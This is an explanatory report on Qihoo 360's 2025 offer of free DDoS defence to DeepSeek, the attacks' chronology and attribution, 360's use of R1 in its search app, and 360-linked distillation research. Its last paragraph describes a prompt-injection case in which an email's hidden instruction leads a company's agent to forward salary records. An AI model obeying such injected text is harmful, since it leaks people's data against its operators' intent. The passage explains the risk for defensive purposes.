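# Qihoo 360 and DeepSeek: the 2025 offer of free cyber defence, the use of DeepSeek's models, and Zhou Hongyi's views

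## Who are 360 and DeepSeek, and what attacks hit DeepSeek in January 2025?

Qihoo 360, usually called 360, is a Chinese internet security company that Zhou Hongyi co-founded in 2005 and still chairs. DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company whose reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, drew worldwide attention in January 2025. On 28 January 2025, while attacks were disrupting DeepSeek's services, 360 publicly offered to defend it for free, according to Huanqiu's *360宣布无偿为DeepSeek提供安全服务 纳米AI搜索开通“DeepSeek高速专线*.

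360 won its audience by giving away antivirus software when competitors charged for it, and made its money from advertising and other services. Its shares traded in New York from 2011 to 2016 and now trade in Shanghai under the name 360 Security Technology Inc. The company also works for the Chinese state. Deng reports in *Chinese cybersecurity firm links US sanctions to its role in uncovering hackers* that Zhou told a company conference in 2024 that 360 had helped Beijing uncover 54 foreign state-level hacking groups, including operatives of the CIA and the US National Security Agency. Zhou also thanked users for putting up with 360's pop-up advertisements, saying that watching them contributed to "national security". In 2020 the US Commerce Department put 360 on its Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to the company. In 2022 the Defense Department added it to a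 list of firms that it ties to the Chinese military. Zhou says 360 was sanctioned because it exposed American hacking.

DeepSeek is much younger, founded in 2023 with backing from the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 it released R1 with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the model's trained parameters and run it. A week later its app passed ChatGPT to become the top free app on the US App Store and also led the free chart in China, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek limits registrations amid large-scale cyberattack* (2025). Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of market value. The rush of new users and the worst of the attacks came within days of each other, so it is hard to say how much of the disruption the attackers caused.

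Most public knowledge of the attacks comes from four Chinese security firms: XLab, NSFOCUS, Antiy and 360 itself. News reports quote XLab most often, and some get its ownership wrong. ChainCatcher's *Qihoo 360* (2025) credits XLab's findings to "Qihoo 360 Xlab". XLab belongs to Qi An Xin, a competitor of 360 whose chairman, Qi Xiangdong, co-founded 360 with Zhou. The confusion is understandable because XLab's researchers came from 360's Netlab, which they call "our former team" in *Botnets Never Die*. All four firms sell security products, and XLab, Antiy and 360 gave their accounts partly through the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper.

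### How the attacks worked

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send traffic to a service until it can no longer answer its real users. The attacker does not need to break in or steal anything. Accounts of the January 2025 attacks on DeepSeek describe reflection attacks, floods of web requests sent through proxies, and botnets.

In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small requests to other people's servers and forges the return address so that the replies go to the victim. The attacks on DeepSeek misused servers running common protocols such as NTP, which sets computers' clocks, and SSDP, which home devices use to find one another. The replies can be far larger than the requests, so the victim can receive much more traffic than the attacker sends. Suppose a 60-byte request produces a 3,000-byte reply, fifty times its size. An attacker sending 200 megabits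 of forged requests per second would then direct 10 gigabits per second at the victim. Real ratios vary widely by protocol. XLab considers such attacks fairly simple to filter out, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025). A chatbot service doesn't need clock replies it never requested, so a network operator can discard them all before they reach it.

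An HTTP flood is harder to filter because it consists of complete, valid web requests like those from a browser. Attackers send the requests through proxies, relay machines that replace the sender's internet address with their own. The victim sees hundreds or thousands of addresses, each loading pages or trying to register at a modest rate, much as the real users of a suddenly popular app would. Limiting requests per address therefore catches little, and blocking the addresses can shut out real customers who share them. One exchange with a generative model also takes far more computing power than an ordinary web page, according to Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek*, so fewer requests can exhaust an AI service's servers.

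A botnet is a large group of infected devices that take orders from their operator through command-and-control servers. XLab saw two botnets attack DeepSeek, HailBot and RapperBot. Both derive from Mirai, a program that takes over cameras, video recorders and home routers, often by trying their factory-set passwords. Mirai's source code leaked in 2016, and since then anyone with modest skill has been able to build a variant. Antiy found that newer RapperBot samples let the operator choose from nine attacks, including an HTTP flood.

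### The chronology

DeepSeek's own record is a single incident log on its status page, with brief updates from 27 January to 8 February (DeepSeek, 2025). XLab gave its findings to the *Global Times* on 29 January and again the next day, for *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), published on 31 January, gives attack times to the second. In early February, unnamed 360 experts gave the company's account to Guo and Ma in *多位网络安全专家接受《环球时报》专访*. All times below are Beijing time.

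| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 6, 7 and 13 January | Suspected HTTP floods through proxies | XLab, via Global Times |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1. Reflection traffic appears during 360's first phase, which until then consisted mainly of light proxy attacks. At 23:21 a reflection attack hits the chat service | Guo and Ma; NSFOCUS |
| 22–26 January | Mostly reflection attacks, with a few proxy floods. NSFOCUS times one attack on the chat service and two on the API, the interface for developers | XLab, via Global Times; NSFOCUS |
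| 27 January, from midday | Heavy proxy floods begin (360's second phase) | Guo and Ma |
| 27 January, 21:33 | DeepSeek starts investigating poor performance of its website and API | DeepSeek |
| 28 January, 00:19 | DeepSeek announces "large-scale malicious attacks" and limits registration | DeepSeek |
| 28 January, early hours | DeepSeek moves its service to a new IP address | Guo and Ma; NSFOCUS |
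| 28 January, 03:00–04:00 | The attacks peak, and mass password guessing begins | XLab, via Global Times |
| 28 January, 13:12 and 15:01 | New reflection attacks hit the main site, the API and the chat service | NSFOCUS |
| 30 January, from about 01:00 | HailBot and RapperBot join in two waves, using 16 command servers and 118 ports (360's third phase). DeepSeek adds another IP address | XLab, via Global Times; Guo and Ma |
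| 8 February, 14:49 | DeepSeek marks the incident as resolved | DeepSeek |

The incident stayed open for almost twelve days, and DeepSeek reported three times during that period that it had put a fix in place. At first, only people with Chinese (+86) phone numbers could open new accounts, though existing users could still log in, according to Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek experiences outages and 'large-scale malicious attacks' amid overwhelming popularity*. Qi Xiangdong later told the Global Times that the attacks had weakened but not stopped, and that Qi An Xin had also found more than 2,000 fake and phishing sites imitating DeepSeek.

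The accounts disagree most about when the attacks began. XLab's date of 3 or 4 January is more than two weeks before the release of R1. NSFOCUS recorded its first attack late on 20 January and noted that R1 came out the same day. If XLab is right, the attacks did not start as a reaction to R1, though R1's success may have drawn in more attackers. But XLab's evidence for the early dates is thin. XLab saw many proxy requests trying to reach DeepSeek and called them "suspected" attacks. The accounts also differ on smaller points. NSFOCUS puts DeepSeek's announcement at 00:06 on 28 January, but DeepSeek's log has only a routine update at that minute and the wording about attacks thirteen minutes later. XLab's later study of RapperBot moves the botnet's attack on DeepSeek to February.

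Some of the disagreement probably arises because the firms monitored different traffic. On 27 and 28 January XLab saw mainly proxy floods, while every attack that NSFOCUS lists for those days used reflection. Both can be correct, since a sensor that picks up forged clock requests will miss web requests passing through a proxy. XLab also had an unusual way to count devices infected with RapperBot. The malware generates 32 possible addresses for its command servers, and in April 2024 XLab registered several that nobody had claimed. Infected devices then began contacting XLab's machines, and XLab counted more than 50,000 devices at the peak of one month. Antiy, which did not observe the attack on DeepSeek, took the names of the two botnets from XLab and analysed samples from its own library.

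It is harder to judge how much 360 observed itself. Its experts attributed their account of the three phases to monitoring data from 360's security model. But XLab had already published the same progression from reflection attacks to proxy floods to botnets, and NSFOCUS had already reported the first change of IP address. 360's account mainly adds the midday start on 27 January, a three-hour surge in captured botnet commands on 30 January and the second new address. Guo and Ma's article contains no underlying data that would separate 360's own observations from the earlier reports.

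The firms counted commands, ports, source addresses and minutes, none of which measures how much traffic reached DeepSeek. XLab reported that attack commands from botnet operators rose more than a hundredfold between 28 and 30 January, but the force of the attack may not have grown in proportion.

That leaves room for doubt. Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security firm ImmuniWeb, suggested in Raywood's *DeepSeek Faces Down Attack Upon Launch* that DeepSeek might simply have been unable to handle its legitimate users and have presented the outage as an attack. XLab and NSFOCUS recorded attacks on DeepSeek's addresses by different methods, so it is unlikely that there was no attack. It is more plausible that legitimate demand contributed to the outage. The attacks that NSFOCUS timed before the change of address lasted 35 minutes on average against the API and a little over an hour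 against the chat service, yet the API was still not fully working on the evening of 28 January. Antiy, which had no doubt about the attacks, also thought that rapid growth in users had already pushed DeepSeek's systems close to their limit. DeepSeek could settle the question from its own traffic records, but TechTarget (2025) noted that it did not specify the nature of the attacks or the attackers.

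### Who was responsible?

Chinese state media quickly pointed to the United States, citing XLab's finding that every address involved in the password guessing was American. BBC News' *China's DeepSeek AI under 'large-scale malicious attacks'* reported the claim but could not verify it. Even if the finding is accurate, it is weak evidence of who ordered the attacks, because attacks like these typically come through machines that the attacker has borrowed, rented or infected. XLab itself noted that half of the addresses were exits of virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to hide where they are. The proxy floods came from addresses in the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China itself. NSFOCUS traced 20% of the attack infrastructure to the United States, 17% to Britain and 9% to Australia, with more than half elsewhere.

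Antiy's chairman, Xiao Xinguang, went further, telling Guo and Ma that the attacks had a fairly distinct political background and that HailBot's operators were hostile to China. The evidence was a line of text, "hail china mainland", which early HailBot samples display when they run. Antiy read it as an attempt to frame China, partly because the phrasing is unnatural in Chinese. But the line doesn't show who wanted DeepSeek offline. A sample of that early version was already in circulation in February 2024, long before most people had heard of DeepSeek. Antiy's *Analysis of Three Variants of the HailBot Botnet Attacking DeepSeek* shows that later versions replaced the line with jokes, including one about wanting to look after cats. According to XLab, HailBot's targets also included sites in the United States, Britain and Germany.

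360's experts warned that the attacks showed a need to guard against "state-level" adversaries, citing their scale, persistence and organisation. NSFOCUS similarly inferred "a professional team" because the attackers found DeepSeek again after it changed its IP address. Neither argument is strong. Anyone can look up a website's new address in a moment, and the next attack that NSFOCUS lists came around midday, hours after the change. DDoS-for-hire services sell scale and organisation. When American prosecutors seized the infrastructure of eight such services in April 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, in *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*, described a market with a "low barrier to entry" in which two of the sites each advertised tens of thousands of attacks a day. A government could hire such a service too, so the evidence does not rule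 one out, but it gives no particular reason to suspect one.

XLab itself concluded that somebody had hired HailBot and RapperBot for the attack on 30 January, because both botnets regularly took orders from customers and each attacked more than 100 targets a day across many countries. This conclusion is more modest and fits the evidence better. XLab also linked RapperBot to the outages at Elon Musk's platform X on 10 March 2025, according to Global Times' *Musk's X outage linked to same botnet that targeted DeepSeek* (2025). Attacks on both a Chinese AI company and an American social network look more like a business than a campaign against China.

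A US criminal case later confirmed this account of RapperBot. On 19 August 2025, federal prosecutors in Alaska charged Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, with aiding and abetting computer intrusions. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, in *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*, Foltz allegedly developed RapperBot and rented it to customers. The botnet used roughly 65,000 to 95,000 infected devices at a time and commonly sent two to three terabits of traffic per second. Investigators had searched Foltz's home and taken control of the botnet on 6 August, and their industry partners reported no RapperBot attacks between then and the charge.

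According to the complaint, as reported by KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the most frequent and lucrative customers were extorting online businesses, including many gambling operations based in China, and China had more victims than any other country. Foltz admitted to splitting the profits equally with a partner known only as "Slaykings". Most customers could attack for no more than 60 seconds at a time, though a few high-paying customers had special arrangements. If the limit already applied in January, a customer who wanted a longer attack on DeepSeek would have had to repeat the order, which would have increased the number of commands that XLab and 360 captured.

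Foltz signed a plea agreement on 21 August 2026, according to the local news outlet Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026). In it, Foltz agrees to plead guilty and admits developing, maintaining and deploying RapperBot from about January 2021 to early August 2025, for personal benefit and for paying customers. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine. When the report was published, Foltz had not yet entered the plea before a judge, and the court had not set a sentencing date.

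The agreement covers January 2025, so if XLab identified the botnet correctly, one of the two botnets that attacked DeepSeek was a commercial service with an operator in Oregon. That fits Antiy's earlier inference of an American cultural background from RapperBot samples, which contained a link to a rap video and a line promoting a little-known rapper. But the operator's nationality does not identify the customer, and the case may never do so. The prosecutors' announcement does not mention DeepSeek, and the government's count of 370,000 attacks on 18,000 victims begins only in April 2025. Foltz wiped the botnet's user and attack logs about once a week, so any record of who ordered the 30 January attack was probably deleted within days.

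RapperBot also accounts for only part of what happened. DeepSeek's service began to fail on 27 January, during the proxy floods and more than two days before XLab saw either botnet. Nobody has publicly identified the people behind those floods. HailBot's operator is also unknown. Antiy compared three versions of HailBot's code in detail but did not name anyone, remarking that attribution takes more resources and costs more than analysing samples.

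## What did 360 offer, and is there evidence that it defended DeepSeek?

360 made its offer on the eve of the Lunar New Year, less than a day after DeepSeek announced that it was under attack. According to Huanqiu, the company issued an open letter promising DeepSeek free, all-round cybersecurity protection. The letter's title translates roughly as "Proposal for full support of the domestic large model DeepSeek". The Chinese word for the document, 倡议书, usually means a public appeal for others to join a cause, not a proposal to one business partner. At the same time, 360 opened what it called a "DeepSeek high-speed line" to R1 in its search app, Nano AI Search.

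360 gave more detail about its app than about its offer to defend DeepSeek. It said that the app's high-speed line had a dedicated machine room protected from attack, and that the company would use "national-level" security capability to guarantee the user experience. That machine room served people using 360's app and wasn't part of the plan to defend DeepSeek. Huanqiu reports only that the protection for DeepSeek's own servers would be free and all-round. It doesn't say which services 360 would protect, how much traffic it could absorb, how long the offer would last or whether the two companies had spoken.

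Protecting R1 inside 360's app is different from protecting DeepSeek. Because R1 has open weights, 360 could run a copy on machines that DeepSeek did not control, and it later did. 360's developer page *SmartBrain API* lists a version of R1 that 360 deployed on Alibaba Cloud. Huawei also supplied cloud servers with its Ascend chips to run R1 for the app, according to 环球网's *360与华为合作 为纳米AI提供高性能算力保障*. An attack on DeepSeek's addresses would not affect these copies, and protecting them would not help anyone log in to DeepSeek's own app.

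Neither source shows whether 360's line of 28 January led to DeepSeek's API or to a separate copy of the model. If it led to the API, 360's machine room protected only 360's end of the connection, and the API was still not fully working that evening. A separate copy is more plausible, because 360 was advertising the service as secure and unobstructed. Such a copy may have helped DeepSeek a little, since anyone who switched to 360's app put less load on DeepSeek's servers. Guo and Ma list Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent alongside 360 among the companies whose platforms were already offering DeepSeek's models by early February.

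### What accepting would have required

360 could add a feature to its own app without asking anyone, but it could not defend DeepSeek's servers alone. Outside firms usually defend against a DDoS attack by sending all incoming traffic through a filtering centre, often called a scrubbing centre. The centre absorbs the attack traffic and passes only genuine requests to the servers.

To set this up, either DeepSeek would have had to change its domain name system entries so that its web addresses led to 360's machines, or whoever controlled DeepSeek's IP addresses would have had to let 360 announce routes to them, which would have drawn the traffic into 360's network. With the first method, DeepSeek would also have needed to move its servers to new, secret addresses and set them to accept connections only from 360. Otherwise, attackers who knew the old addresses could have bypassed the filter.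 These changes can take effect within hours, so DeepSeek could have accepted the offer quickly.

Once the traffic was passing through 360, the HTTP floods would have been the main difficulty, partly because their requests arrive encrypted. To inspect the contents, 360 would have needed DeepSeek's encryption keys or a valid certificate for its domain, which would also have let it read what users typed to the chatbot. Without either, 360 could have filtered on cruder signs such as the timing of connections, but it would have let more of the flood through or blocked more real users. Only DeepSeek had its users' account histories, which are often a better guide to whether a visitor is genuine.

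DeepSeek had reasons to hesitate even if 360 was competent. 360 develops its own language models and runs an app that competes for the same users. It is also under American sanctions, and sending foreign users' conversations through its network would have given DeepSeek's critics abroad another argument. There is no evidence that DeepSeek considered this, but a company in its position normally would before handing over its traffic.

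Filtering is also only part of defending against a DDoS attack. Xiao Xinguang, Antiy's chairman, told Guo and Ma that the methods are fairly mature, but that the service's operator, infrastructure providers and regulators have to work together. Besides filtering, Xiao recommended spreading the service over several regions and network links, balancing the load between servers, adding bandwidth and adjusting the security rules as conditions change. DeepSeek and its hosting companies would have had to do much of that themselves, whoever ran the filter.

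360 appeared to have the right equipment. The company files its reports in Shanghai as 三六零, and its *2024年度环境、社会及管治（ESG）报告* (environmental, social and governance report for 2024) lists a cloud protection service for websites and a firewall for web applications among its products. According to its *2024 年年度报告* (annual report for 2024), 360 had 210 data centres, more than 200,000 servers and "4,000G" of outbound bandwidth, which presumably means 4,000 gigabits, or 4 terabits, per second. If 360 could receive traffic at a similar rate, one attack at RapperBot's usual two to three terabits per second would have taken up half to three-quarters of the capacity that 360's other services also needed. Without a figure for the traffic that reached DeepSeek, it is hard to say whether 360 could have coped.

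"All-round" protection would have meant going much further into DeepSeek's systems, as a discovery announced the day after the offer shows. On 29 January the American cloud security firm Wiz disclosed that a DeepSeek database had been open to the public (Crouse, 2025, *DeepSeek Locked Down Public Database Access That Exposed Chat History*). The database used ClickHouse, software often chosen for storing logs, and anyone could reach it through two DeepSeek web addresses without a password. It held users' chat histories, internal logs and secret keys for DeepSeek's programming interfaces (InfoQ, 2025). An intruder could have taken full control of the database and gained greater access to other parts of DeepSeek's systems.

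Wiz researcher Gal Nagli checked which of DeepSeek's services were open to the internet, and the firm said it found the database "within minutes" (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek closed it quickly after Wiz got in touch. The security company ANY.RUN thought the exposure was probably unrelated to the attacks (*Cyber Attacks on DeepSeek AI*, 2025).

DDoS filtering would not have fixed this weakness. A filter detects floods of traffic and suspicious web requests, but someone copying records from an open database may need only one ordinary-looking connection. If the filter covered only DeepSeek's website and API, that connection might have bypassed it. Strict firewall rules introduced alongside the filter could have closed the database to outsiders by accident, but only if DeepSeek had applied them to that machine too. The direct remedy was to require a password and take the database off the public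 internet.

360 could have helped with this kind of problem. Its product list includes tools for finding a customer's internet-facing systems, scanning them for weaknesses and putting a firewall in front of databases. It could also have looked for exposed services from outside, as Wiz did, and told DeepSeek privately. But 360 would have needed DeepSeek to give it access before it could check the machines behind DeepSeek's public addresses or change their settings.

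### Did DeepSeek accept?

There is no known public reply from DeepSeek, contract between the companies, or later statement by Zhou that the protection went ahead. The Hacker News' *Top-Rated Chinese AI App DeepSeek Limits Registrations Amid Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes a notice in which DeepSeek thanks users for their understanding and does not mention any outside defender.

360's experts had a good opportunity to describe any work defending DeepSeek when they spoke to Guo and Ma in early February. They did not claim that 360 had filtered any traffic or worked on DeepSeek's systems. They said DeepSeek itself had responded by changing its IP addresses, warned that the threat to it remained, and drew lessons for other companies. The monitoring they cited does not require the victim's cooperation.

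The timing of the recovery is weak evidence about whether 360 defended DeepSeek. New users were still having trouble joining on 5 February, according to ANY.RUN, and DeepSeek marked the incident as resolved three days later. 360 could have been helping even though the recovery was slow. DeepSeek could also have recovered without 360 by adding capacity, buying protection from another supplier or waiting for the attackers to lose interest.

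360's corporate reports from spring 2025 are a little more informative. The annual report formally covers 2024, but the company also used it to publicise later work. In its review of operations, the company says it traced cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games of early 2025 to the US National Security Agency and identified three of the agency's operatives. DeepSeek appears in the review as a supplier of models to the search app, as an example of China's progress in AI and as a source of new security problems for companies that adopt its models. The company does not mention any service to DeepSeek there, although defending it a few weeks earlier would have fitted easily beside the work on the Games.

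三六零's ESG report is similar. Zhou's letter as chairman and the account of the year's main achievements, which again includes the Asian Winter Games, both mention DeepSeek but say nothing about protecting it. Free help for a celebrated Chinese company would have especially suited a report on corporate responsibility, and Zhou's letter does promote 360's free security model and its services for small businesses.

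Zhou also took questions from investors on 30 April 2025. The company's summary, 三六零's *关于参加 2024 年度沪市主板人工智能专题集体业绩说明会情况的公告* (2025), contains three questions and answers. DeepSeek comes up in all three answers, as proof that Chinese open-source models can compete with American ones and as the model that turned the industry towards slower, step-by-step reasoning. The summary doesn't mention 360 defending DeepSeek, but this omission is less significant because the briefing was about AI and none of the three questions concerned security.

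Given this silence, a large, lasting defence by 360 looks unlikely, though small or informal help remains possible. 360 announced the offer publicly and regularly publicises its security work, including work for the state, so it would have had good reason to mention carrying DeepSeek's traffic through a major attack. Help behind the scenes could still have gone unreported, because a free service brings in no revenue to report, security companies often keep their clients' names confidential, and DeepSeek might have insisted on secrecy. Staff at the two companies could also have exchanged lists of attacking addresses without a contract.

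A more direct test would be to check historical internet records for signs that DeepSeek sent its traffic through 360. If it did, its web addresses would probably have led to 360's network for a time, or routing records would show 360 announcing routes to DeepSeek's addresses. Several organisations keep both kinds of record, and anyone with access could look for such a change between 28 January and 8 February 2025. The records would not reveal whether 360 advised DeepSeek or worked on its internal systems.

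### Why would 360 make the offer?

Zhou did seem to feel strongly about DeepSeek. In the days after the offer, he wrote several Weibo posts supporting the company. In one, quoted in the Chongqing newspaper 重庆商报's *DeepSeek霸屏 谁是“大赢家* (2025), he complained that the US government was using every means against DeepSeek and reacting more extremely than it had to Huawei. On 6 February he released a video calling American bans on DeepSeek ignorant of technology, according to Global Times' *US' ban on DeepSeek shows ignorance of technology* (2025). Given the sanctions on 360, his sympathy was probably sincere. Expressing it also carried little risk, since defending DeepSeek was popular in China and in line with the state's position.

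360 also had a long history of giving security away, and not only antivirus software. China Daily reported in August 2024 that the company would give its security model free to customers who bought its standard products. In May 2025 a senior vice-president, Zhao Jun, said that 360 was providing free hosted security to nearly 2.8 million companies, mostly small ones, according to 环球网's *2025全球贸易投资促进峰会举办 三六零出席共商数智时代创新生态* (2025). The offer to DeepSeek was therefore plausibly sincere. 360 had the products, was used to providing security free, and by its own account held 25 billion yuan in cash reserves at the end of 2024.

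But free security has always been part of 360's commercial strategy. The company reports that its free software has reached 1.5 billion devices, which supply it with data about new threats. Advertising and related services, which depend on the software's users, provided just over half of its revenue in 2024. That year, its income from security and other business fell by 27% to 1.29 billion yuan, and the company lost 1.09 billion yuan overall, according to 三六零. Defending DeepSeek would have been good publicity for the security business when it needed it.

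The clearest commercial motive is in the announcement itself. Huanqiu gives more space to Nano AI Search than to the defence of DeepSeek, and its coverage of the app includes 17 holiday video effects that could make people in photographs dance or set off fireworks. 360 hoped to attract people who couldn't get into DeepSeek's own service that week, so it stood to gain from the outage it was offering to help end. That doesn't make the offer insincere, and Zhou may well have wanted both to help DeepSeek and to promote the app. But 360 could count on the publicity whether or not DeepSeek replied, and the free protection cost it nothing if DeepSeek never did.

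## How did 360 build DeepSeek's models into its own products and research?

Nano AI Search was two months old when 360 opened its "high-speed line" to R1. 360 launched the app on 27 November 2024 as a tool that could rewrite search results or turn them into videos, according to TechNode's *360 launches Nano Search redefining search engines with AI integration* (2024). The app already used other companies' models, so 360 could add R1 without building a new product.

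360 also had its own reasoning model, 360zhinao2-o1, which it released in December 2024, a month before R1. According to 三六零, the model explores possible chains of reasoning as branches of a tree and checks itself for mistakes. But DeepSeek was widely known by late January, and 360 advertised R1.

### How Nano AI Search uses R1

360 calls the system behind the app Collaboration of Experts (CoE). One model identifies what the user wants, another decides which models should handle the task, and more than 50 models from 16 Chinese developers can do the work, including DeepSeek's models, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen. The name resembles "mixture of experts", the design DeepSeek uses inside R1. CoE chooses between complete models made by different companies, while a mixture of experts is a single model that activates only some of its internal parts for each piece of text.

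Suppose a user in Chengdu asks whether an electric or a petrol car would cost less over five years, and wants the answer as a script for a one-minute video. 360 describes CoE only in outline, so the choice of models here is illustrative:

1. The intent model splits the request into a search for current prices, a calculation and a piece of writing.
2. The routing model matches each part to a tool. It might send the calculation to R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, and the writing to Doubao.
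3. The app searches the web for the prices of cars, electricity and petrol, and adds the results to the text that it sends to R1. Without them, R1 would have to rely on whatever prices it had seen in training.
4. R1 compares the total costs, Doubao turns the comparison into a script, and a video model could then produce the film.

This arrangement can save money by using a small model for easy questions that would waste R1's computing power, but it also creates more chances for error. If the intent model mistakes the question for a simple request for facts, R1 may never receive it. If the search returns a wrong petrol price, the error will pass through R1 into the finished script. Whether CoE does better than sending everything to R1 depends on how often the router chooses well, which the number of models doesn't show. Users could also choose a model themselves, according to 环球网.

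360 soon changed the system to handle longer tasks. In a June 2025 talk reported by 环球网, Liang Zhihui, the 360 vice-president in charge of Nano AI, divided AI search into stages. He said second-stage search engines, which use a large model to identify the user's intent, were still not much better to use than first-stage ones. 360's third stage added a "task engine" that plans its own steps. By the end of April, the company had also connected the app to more than 100 outside tools through MCP, a common standard for linking models to software. According to 三六零, the company told investors that such agents had become practical because models like DeepSeek's were cheap to run and could break a complex task into parts.

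环球网 reported in early March 2025 that 360 ran the full R1 on Huawei's Ascend servers, rather than one of the smaller versions DeepSeek derived from it. The full model has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, far more than one AI chip's memory could hold at the time, so each copy of the model has to run across many chips. Huawei's chips also suited 360 because it was under American sanctions. The article doesn't give the number of servers, the speed or the price.

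The app's mobile version had more than 19 million monthly users by 31 March 2025, according to 三六零. The company attributes the figure to AI产品榜, a WeChat account that ranks AI products, but doesn't explain in its report how the account arrived at it. The numbers of models, developers and connected tools come only from 360. None of these figures shows how many people used DeepSeek's models in the app, or whether R1 worked better there than in DeepSeek's own app. Both apps could run the same weights, so any difference would have come mainly from speed, reliability and the quality of the search results.

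### Research built on R1

In March 2025, researchers connected to 360 published two papers on getting R1's kind of reasoning into much smaller models. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 64 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so it can fit on a single large AI chip. The research matched the outlook 360 gave investors that April, which was that specialised models of different sizes would increasingly work together and that small ones would be good enough for some uses.

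360 was fairly clearly involved in both papers. Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) list "Qiyuan Tech" as their employer in *Light-R1*, but they give a 360.cn contact address and published their code under Qihoo 360's name. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who wrote *TinyR1-32B-Preview*, came from Qiyuan Tech and Peking University and also released their model through a Qihoo 360 account. Qiyuan Tech is almost certainly Beijing Qiyuan Technology, which 三六零 (2026) names as a wholly owned subsidiary involved in 360's AI research centre.

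Both teams used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. DeepSeek had already done this itself, releasing "distilled" versions of Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on R1's output. Wen and colleagues wanted to see whether they could do better with public data. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which did not yet produce long chains of reasoning, and trained it in stages:

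- They collected about a million mathematics questions with known answers, and used a small model to filter out the easy ones.
- R1 answered the remaining 76,000 or so. The researchers discarded its wrong answers and trained the Qwen model on the correct ones.
- They trained it again on about 3,000 of the hardest questions, chosen because R1 itself got them right only some of the time.
- They showed the model pairs of answers, a correct one from R1 and a wrong one of its own, and trained it to prefer R1's.
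- They merged the weights of three versions of the model into one.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, Light-R1's score rose from 16.6% to 69.0% after the main round of training. Training on the hardest questions raised it to 73.0%, preference training to 75.8% and merging models to 76.6%. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. The 2024 test has 30 questions, so the four-point lead is little more than one question. Light-R1 led by almost ten points on the 2025 exam, which is better evidence because the questions were very new.

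The training that improved the model's mathematics also weakened it somewhat in other subjects. Its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 64.3% to 60.6% when it trained on the hardest maths questions. Its final score on a coding test was 44.7%, compared with 58.8% for DeepSeek's distilled model.

The 3,000 hard questions were more useful as extra training for DeepSeek's own distilled models. They raised the 32-billion-parameter version's score on the 2024 exam to 78.1% and also improved its science and coding. The team then applied reinforcement learning to the 14-billion-parameter version, in which a model tries many problems and a program rewards correct answers. This added another 1.7 points after 42 hours on 128 Nvidia A100 chips.

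Sun and colleagues started from DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model. They made three copies and trained one on mathematics, one on coding and one on science, using worked solutions from R1 and public collections. They then merged the copies, taking parameters from each new copy only where they differed strongly from the existing model. They did this to avoid a common problem in mixed training, where progress in one subject undoes progress in another.

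| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Light-R1-32B, from Qwen | 32 billion | 76.6% | 61.8% |
| Light-R1-32B-DS, from DeepSeek's distilled model | 32 billion | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| TinyR1-32B-Preview | 32 billion | 78.1% | 65.0% |
| Light-R1-14B-DS, from DeepSeek's distilled model | 14 billion | 74.0% | 61.7% |

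TinyR1 came close to R1 in mathematics but was 6.5 points behind in science. Its science answers were also 62% longer, which offsets part of the saving from its smaller size. Merging worked a little better than training one model on all three subjects together, although the jointly trained model, which scored 75.3% in mathematics, was slightly ahead in science.

Merging specialised copies of a model saves computing time when the copies already exist and a team wants to try new combinations. Sun and colleagues stress that merging took 4 chip-hours, against 740 for retraining on mixed data, but the 4 hours exclude training the three copies. The paper puts the whole process at 744 chip-hours, or about $1,500, so a team starting afresh would need about as much computing as retraining.

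Wen and colleagues say that training Light-R1-32B took six hours on 12 Nvidia H800 chips and cost $1,000. At the price given for TinyR1, about $2 per chip-hour, that would cost less than $150, so they probably meant 12 servers with eight chips each. Either way, the $1,000 would not include the cost of getting R1 to answer the 76,000 questions.

The researchers tested their own models, but the scores are fairly credible. Wen's team first reproduced DeepSeek's published results to within 1.5 points, ran each question 64 times, and removed training questions that matched the tests. Both teams released their models, data and code, so others could check the work.

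These results are now out of date. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a model of the same size released the same month, already scored 79.5% on the 2024 exam. A Chinese government research institute found that the leading language models had improved by about 30% overall by December 2025, according to 中国证券报 (2026), and by late 2026 the best could solve problems far harder than those in school contests. The papers still show how much 360 gained from R1's open release. DeepSeek supplied the worked answers, helped to identify the hard questions and provided the starting point for most of the models in the table. 360's main contribution was to show that a small, well-chosen set of problems could still improve DeepSeek's distilled models.

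### Selling security to DeepSeek's users

The rush to adopt DeepSeek also gave 360 a chance to sell security. In March 2025, Zhou argued that Chinese government bodies and companies installing the models on their own machines needed a new kind of protection. In Global Times' *‘Using AI to secure AI’ in large language model applications* (2025), he named three areas of risk: the base model, the knowledge base and the agents that act on the model's instructions.

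A company might run R1 on its own server, connect it to internal documents and let it send emails. The base model may invent a legal rule, which an employee then follows. The chatbot may reveal salary records from the knowledge base to anyone who asks. An outsider may send the company an email with a hidden instruction to forward those records, and an agent that reads the email may follow it. This attack is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text to make a model ignore its instructions, leak data or misuse its tools.

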